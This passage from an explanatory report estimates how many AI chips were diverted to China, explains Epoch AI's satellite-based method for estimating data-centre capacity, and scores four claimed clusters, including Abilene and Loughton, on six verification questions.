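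According to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*, Huang apologised to Nvidia's staff on 8 November for having been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. Nvidia said it was investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, but that it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had been compromised. President Trump said the FBI was looking into the relationship. Nvidia at first said Huang would stay, but he resigned on 12 November after reports of another relationship, with an executive who reported to him.

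Nvidia's announcement did not mention either relationship, the second set of reports did not concern Megaspeed, and no inquiry had found that Nvidia gave Megaspeed improper access. The resignation is therefore poor evidence about Megaspeed's chips. Whether Nvidia favoured Megaspeed over other customers would matter a good deal to buyers still waiting for GPUs.

### How many chips got through

Adding up the US cases gives a rough minimum for the diversions prosecutors allege. The specified diversions in the Super Micro case, Lui's servers, and the part of Hsu's purchases that was apparently exported total almost $900 million. The two smallest cases add perhaps a few tens of millions. About $900 million would buy 16,000 to 28,000 GPUs. If every server in the Super Micro case went to China, the total would be about $2.9 billion, or 52,000 to 91,000 GPUs. Most of these allegations remain unproven.

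In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate includes undetected smuggling, which can't be counted directly, so the researchers relied largely on public reports.

The median estimate covers only one year, yet it exceeds even the highest count of GPUs in all six US prosecutions combined. It may be too high, since news reports can describe the same shipment twice or repeat a seller's exaggerated claims. But the court cases are unlikely to cover most of the trade, because prosecutors bring charges only when they can identify a suspect and have enough evidence.

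If all the chips in the think tank's median estimate were H100s, they would supply 16% of the peak computing power of the 100,000 Rubin GPUs in the example. The full $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy H100s and H200s with only 5 to 9% of that computing power. The same sum would cover nearly 80% of the cost of 100,000 H100s, which is about $3.2 billion. The claim that smugglers have moved enough chips for a leading cluster may therefore be right by the standards of 2024 but not by those of late 2026.

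### One large cluster or many small ones

None of the US cases establishes that diverted GPUs were used together in one large cluster. The charges mostly cover conduct up to the shipment. In the Hsu case, prosecutors declined to speculate about how the chips were being used.

The Super Micro case is the most likely to have supplied a large cluster, because so many servers moved in a short time. If the hardware consisted of H100s and H200s, the $510 million portion would need about 10 to 18 MW of IT power, and the full $2.5 billion would need about 50 to 87 MW. Both are below the 100 MW used here to define a large cluster. Prosecutors also refer to several customers and delivery locations in China, so the servers probably didn't all go to one building.

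The smaller cases are more consistent with many separate installations. The brokers bought different chip models at different times, often through several companies, and agents seized some of the shipments. A buyer can combine chips from several brokers, but training works best on large groups of similar machines, and the owner of smuggled servers can't easily get spare parts from the manufacturer. A few hundred or a few thousand GPUs are still useful for running finished AI models or training smaller ones.

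Chinese companies that wanted a large working cluster could also take the simpler option of renting one in Malaysia or Indonesia, where the operator could buy its racks openly and get technical support. The reported $2 billion of Megaspeed chips in Southeast Asia exceeds the total that prosecutors have specified as diverted in all six US cases.

The detected cases could still be misleading. Every US case involves a person or supplier in the United States, where agents can seize goods and make arrests. A large sale between two Asian companies would be harder for US prosecutors to reach. The best-organised networks are presumably also the least likely to appear in court, and a single one supplying a Chinese data centre could change the conclusions drawn from these cases.

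Charges also come long after the shipments. Lui was arrested nearly two years after his alleged shipments ended in 2024. NVL72 racks do not appear by name in any of the US cases. If somebody has diverted the newest racks, the first court records may not appear until 2028.

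## Checking whether a claimed cluster exists

Court records can take years to appear, so a lender or customer needs other evidence that a firm has the cluster it claims. Building a large cluster involves clearing land, applying for permits and installing rows of cooling units, and the owner has to buy the chips from one of a few companies. Outsiders can check much of this, but they can't see the chips, so they have to estimate the cluster's computing power indirectly.

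### Epoch AI's method at Abilene

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find a site, study it and use what they see to estimate its power and number of chips. Stargate Abilene in Texas, built by the developer Crusoe, is a good example of such a site. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

Epoch learns of most sites from announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It finds some by accident, as when its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio. To tell a data centre from a warehouse, the researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

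Analysts then date the construction. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less show individual cooling fans, such as those at Abilene, where rows of chillers have 24 fans each.

Documents provide some details that the images can't show. For Abilene, Epoch had an air permit application with blueprints of the first two buildings, a state filing with completion dates, and a Crusoe report that gave power capacity and the number of GPUs.

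To estimate power from the cooling equipment, Epoch uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity of a unit comes from a statistical model of hundreds of cooling products, based on features such as the number and width of their fans. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. If Epoch knows which chips are inside, it can use a second formula, which it trusts more:

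IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch thinks Building 1 at Abilene holds about 50,000 GPUs and has 103 MW of IT power. Working backwards, that is 1.8 kW of server power per GPU, or 130 kW for a rack of 72, in the middle of the range for Blackwell racks given earlier. Each GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the building has 127,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* repeats the calculation as the site grows:

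| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Images from March and an Oracle statement from April |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
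| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from the pace of earlier buildings |

The last row has the weakest evidence. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch assumed that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had. The best-supported figure for Abilene is therefore 618 MW, a quarter less than the 824 MW in Epoch's ranking.

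The May row shows why a finished exterior isn't enough to establish that a building is operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March, but few cars were parked beside them. On 22 April Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of only two buildings.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch's six sources for the power of each Abilene building, including company reports and its own models, gave figures from 139 to 190 MW, including cooling. Epoch settled on 147 MW. It also wrote that a 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings, although at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW. Gas turbines may have covered the difference. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, found permits for 360 MW of gas turbines, but the turbines were not all finished until January 2026.

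Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a site's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the cooling model predicts. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were much closer, at 77% to 118% of that estimate. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data, so it may be less accurate on a new site.

One of the model's best results, for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, supports the estimate of cooling more than the estimate of computing power. Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat, close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by the water flow in a permit. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building there. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or Epoch may have relied on other evidence for the computers.

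Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them.

Epoch's usual error factor of 1.4 would put Abilene's eight buildings between about 590 and 1,150 MW. The uncertainty for the first six is probably smaller, because Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported. However, Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project, so their figures don't independently confirm each other.

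### Comparing announcements with images

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites, has also used them to check company announcements about data centres. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said that work had begun and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground, so work had begun as Khazna said.

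In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But the same announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, more than a year after the original date, which already looked unlikely from the images.

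Images can also support a company's figures. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, a new substation looked about the same size as one rated at 150 MW, and the local utility later confirmed that capacity. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW, so they could reveal a tenfold exaggeration but not a 30% one.

The Federation's author also worked on Epoch's satellite project, so the two are not independent tests of the method. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images show little about the number or type of chips in a building, which is still largely true. When no document names the chips, Epoch assumes the owner installed whatever it had been buying a quarter earlier. A hall with working chillers and half its racks missing could therefore appear in Epoch's data as full.

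### How much of the world this covers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reports that Epoch had identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The total is probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch's figures for Google's share, given earlier, imply about the same number.

The 15% figure is out of date. The paper cites a 2025 version of Epoch's database, which had little more than a dozen sites. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By the end of November it had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and on 3 December Epoch estimated its coverage at 46%. The range is wide, from 30% to 79%, because nobody knows the world total precisely.

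Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Epoch has also studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and estimates that it has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Small or dispersed sites are harder to find than large campuses. If a firm claims to have 20 MW in a rented hall, the site's absence from the database is very weak evidence against the claim. Epoch would be much less likely to miss a 500 MW campus in Texas that had been running for a year.

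### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Researchers can also start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's sales data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million (78%) to a named owner, far more than anyone has found in identified buildings. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners.

Sales records are a strong way to check a claimed cluster because so few companies make the chips and their memory. A firm can put a cluster in an old factory or divide it among several towns, but it still has to get the chips from somebody. Sales records also cover small sites, and they can show the exact type of chip, which satellite images can't.

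However, public sales data are much less precise than actual sales records. Epoch's ownership figures are estimates, and a newcomer's 10,000 GPUs would not be noticeable among the 3.4 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss a far more complete system for international agreements, in which inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to the building where it is installed. No such system exists, and it would need chipmakers and governments to cooperate. A sale also doesn't prove where the chips are now. For example, Megaspeed's purchases are better documented than the location of all its servers.

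A firm can offer much of this evidence voluntarily. It could let an accountant check the serial numbers of its machines against the delivery papers and confirm them with the manufacturer. That would be better evidence of the number and type of chips than any satellite image. Satellite images and utility records would show whether the site has enough cooling and power to run the chips.

### Six questions to ask

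The following test puts these kinds of evidence together:

| Question | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the money committed? | An announced total or a letter of intent | A signed loan or lease for this site, disclosed in a filing |
| Has the supplier confirmed the order? | The buyer's own statement | The supplier's statement of quantity and date, or delivery papers |
| Is power contracted? | A place in the grid queue | A signed connection with a date the utility confirms, or working generators |
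| Are permits granted? | An application or outline approval | Final permits for the full size of the project |
| Is construction visible? | An artist's impression or a ground-breaking ceremony | Dated images of cooling equipment and a substation |
| Has a customer used the machines? | A signed contract | Revenue in the provider's accounts, or the customer's own confirmation |

The last two are the hardest to fake. A firm faking a finished site would have to buy most of the equipment a real one needs, apart from the chips. Faking a customer's use would require the customer to lie as well, and a listed company would risk prosecution by recording revenue it hadn't earned. Strong evidence of a customer's use also makes the first two questions less important, because somebody must already have paid for the chips and received them.

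Permits are also hard to fake, since anyone can check with the issuing authority. But they cost little compared with a cluster, and many projects with permits are never built. The same is true of a place in the grid queue. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has complained that many applications are speculative and wants data-centre developers to pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. The developer of a 90 MW site would then pay £21–64 million, which would make an accepted connection much better evidence that the developer is serious.

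Financial evidence varies more in quality than other kinds. A filing is much stronger evidence than a post or press release, as SpaceX's $40 billion deal showed. Confirmation from a supplier would be valuable, but chipmakers seldom discuss individual orders, so an order may be real even if no supplier has publicly confirmed it.

The evidence also has to be about the specific cluster being claimed. A company with several projects can truthfully report billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of GPUs without having assigned any of them to that cluster.

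### Loughton

Nscale, a London neocloud, announced plans in January 2025 for a data centre at Loughton in Essex, due to open in the fourth quarter of 2026. It would start at 50 MW, could grow to 90 MW and would hold up to 45,000 GB200 GPUs, according to Capacity's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion*. In September 2025 Microsoft became the main customer, and the plan changed to 23,040 of the newer GB300s.

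The planned 50 MW was plausible for 23,040 GPUs, which would need about 47 MW at Abilene's ratio of power to chips. By March 2026, Nscale had raised over $4.9 billion and reported a contracted supply of 200,000 GB300s, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. The site had received outline planning approval in 2024.

That same month, *The Guardian* reported that a local company was still storing scaffolding on the site. According to Arab 48's *تحقيق* (2026), a summary of the investigation, land records did not yet list Nscale as the owner, and the government described the investment as an intention to spend money rather than a binding contract. Britain's AI minister replied that the announced sums were for a pipeline of projects and that nobody was claiming the data centres were already running (City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid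 'phantom funding' scrutiny*). That was a fair description of the sums, but it meant they were not evidence that a cluster existed.

Nscale expected to start construction in the second quarter of 2026. It later won planning permission despite objections, and moved the opening to 2027. It had an agreed 90 MW grid connection but then learned that the electricity would not arrive in time, according to The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on*. In July the European start-up news site Sifted reported that Nscale was discussing fuel cells with the American company Bloom Energy.

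Microsoft withdrew in October. The local network operator had reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had announced for the site, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

The Loughton site was a scaffolding yard. The test should have given that much more weight than the money, chips, grid connection, planning approval and signed customer that a generous reader could have credited to the project before the power problem became public. The date of the grid connection also mattered more than the connection itself. In June 2026, 315 British data-centre projects with a combined demand of 73 GW were waiting for the grid, while national peak demand was about 45 GW (IBTimes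 UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*).

The failure at Loughton doesn't mean that Nscale's other clusters don't exist. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* lists a site in Portugal with 33 MW of IT power, where Microsoft was already using Nscale's chips in July. Nscale's site at Narvik in Norway was still under construction in August, and ITPro reports that the company's Norwegian project is believed to be late. Nscale has also announced loans for sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina, which are evidence of funding for those sites but not for Loughton.

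The company's accounts show a similar gap between contracts and working machines. Its prospectus lists $103.4 billion of customer contracts at the end of August 2026, but its first-half revenue that year was only about $141 million, according to Journal du Net's *Microsoft se retire du projet de centre de données d'IA avec Nscale*.

### South Jeolla

In February 2025 Stock Farm Road, a young investment company, announced a 3 GW AI data centre in South Jeolla, a province in south-western South Korea. Its co-founder Brian Koo is a grandson of LG's founder. The company planned to start construction in the winter of 2025 and finish in 2028, at a cost of up to $35 billion.

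The $35 billion budget would not have paid for a working 3 GW cluster. Epoch's cost model estimates $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for land, buildings and utilities, and $26 billion for servers and networks. Three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, including $36 billion for construction. If the 3 GW included power for cooling, the total would still be around $90 billion. The budget makes sense only if the plan was to provide buildings and power and have tenants bring their own chips.

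South Jeolla's schedule was also ambitious. The project would have had to add capacity about three times as fast as Abilene, where eight buildings took about 29 months from land clearing to Epoch's estimated completion date. Its developer had no record of building anything comparable.

The announcement described a plan and an agreement between the company and the province, which isn't enough to answer any of the six questions. That is normal for a new project, so it doesn't suggest that the plan was insincere. The claim is easy to check because, if work had begun on the promised date, a 3 GW campus would by now have a large area of cleared ground with foundations and roofs. The scores below are for the project as announced and don't reflect any later progress.

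### Del Complex

Some news sites have reported an artwork as a real plan for a computing cluster. The work, presented by Del Complex in October 2023, described a floating cluster of 10,000 H100s that would operate in international waters, beyond the reach of national AI rules. Del Complex was created by the artist Sterling Crispin and called itself an alternate-reality corporation.

The claim was believable partly because President Biden had just issued his executive order on AI, which included reporting rules for large clusters, and partly because the claimed cluster was modest in size. 10,000 H100s cost about $320 million at the prices given earlier and need around 13 MW. Even a reader who didn't know about the artist had reason to doubt the claim, because there was no lender, chip supplier or customer to confirm any part of it, and a convincing website and pictures of a barge cost very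 little to make.

### The scores

Abilene serves as the control. In the table, a yes counts as one point and a partial answer as half a point:

| Question | Abilene, November 2026 | Loughton, October 2026 | South Jeolla, as announced | Del Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | Yes, implied by the delivered chips | Partly: the company has funds, but none visibly tied to the site | No, only a target | No |
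| Order confirmed | Yes, implied by delivery | Partly: Nscale reports a general supply contract | No | No |
| Power contracted | Yes: substations and gas turbines on site | No: not enough before the 2030s | No | No |
| Permits granted | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Construction visible | Yes, all eight buildings | No sign of it in March 2026 | No, not yet due | No |
| Machines used by a customer | Yes for six buildings, according to Oracle | No, and the customer has left | No | No |
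| **Score out of six** | **6** | **2** | **0** | **0** |

Abilene's first six buildings pass every check. The evidence is weakest for the last one, because Oracle's phrase "delivered to the customer" doesn't show how heavily OpenAI uses the machines. The revenue SpaceX recorded from Anthropic is stronger evidence that a customer is using a cluster.

South Jeolla and Del Complex have the same score for different reasons. Almost every real cluster would have scored zero when it was first proposed, so a low score matters more as the promised opening approaches. A project due in three years may reasonably have no visible construction. Loughton had none about nine months before it was due to open, and a data centre usually takes at least 18 months to build.

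The test is also less reliable for firms that move into existing buildings. The investigation that included a visit to Loughton found that CoreWeave had installed new Nvidia chips in existing British data centres, although its publicity had suggested the data centres were new. Satellite images would have shown little construction there, even though the chips had been installed. For a claim like that, the power contract, the supplier's records and the customer's confirmation are more useful than satellite images.
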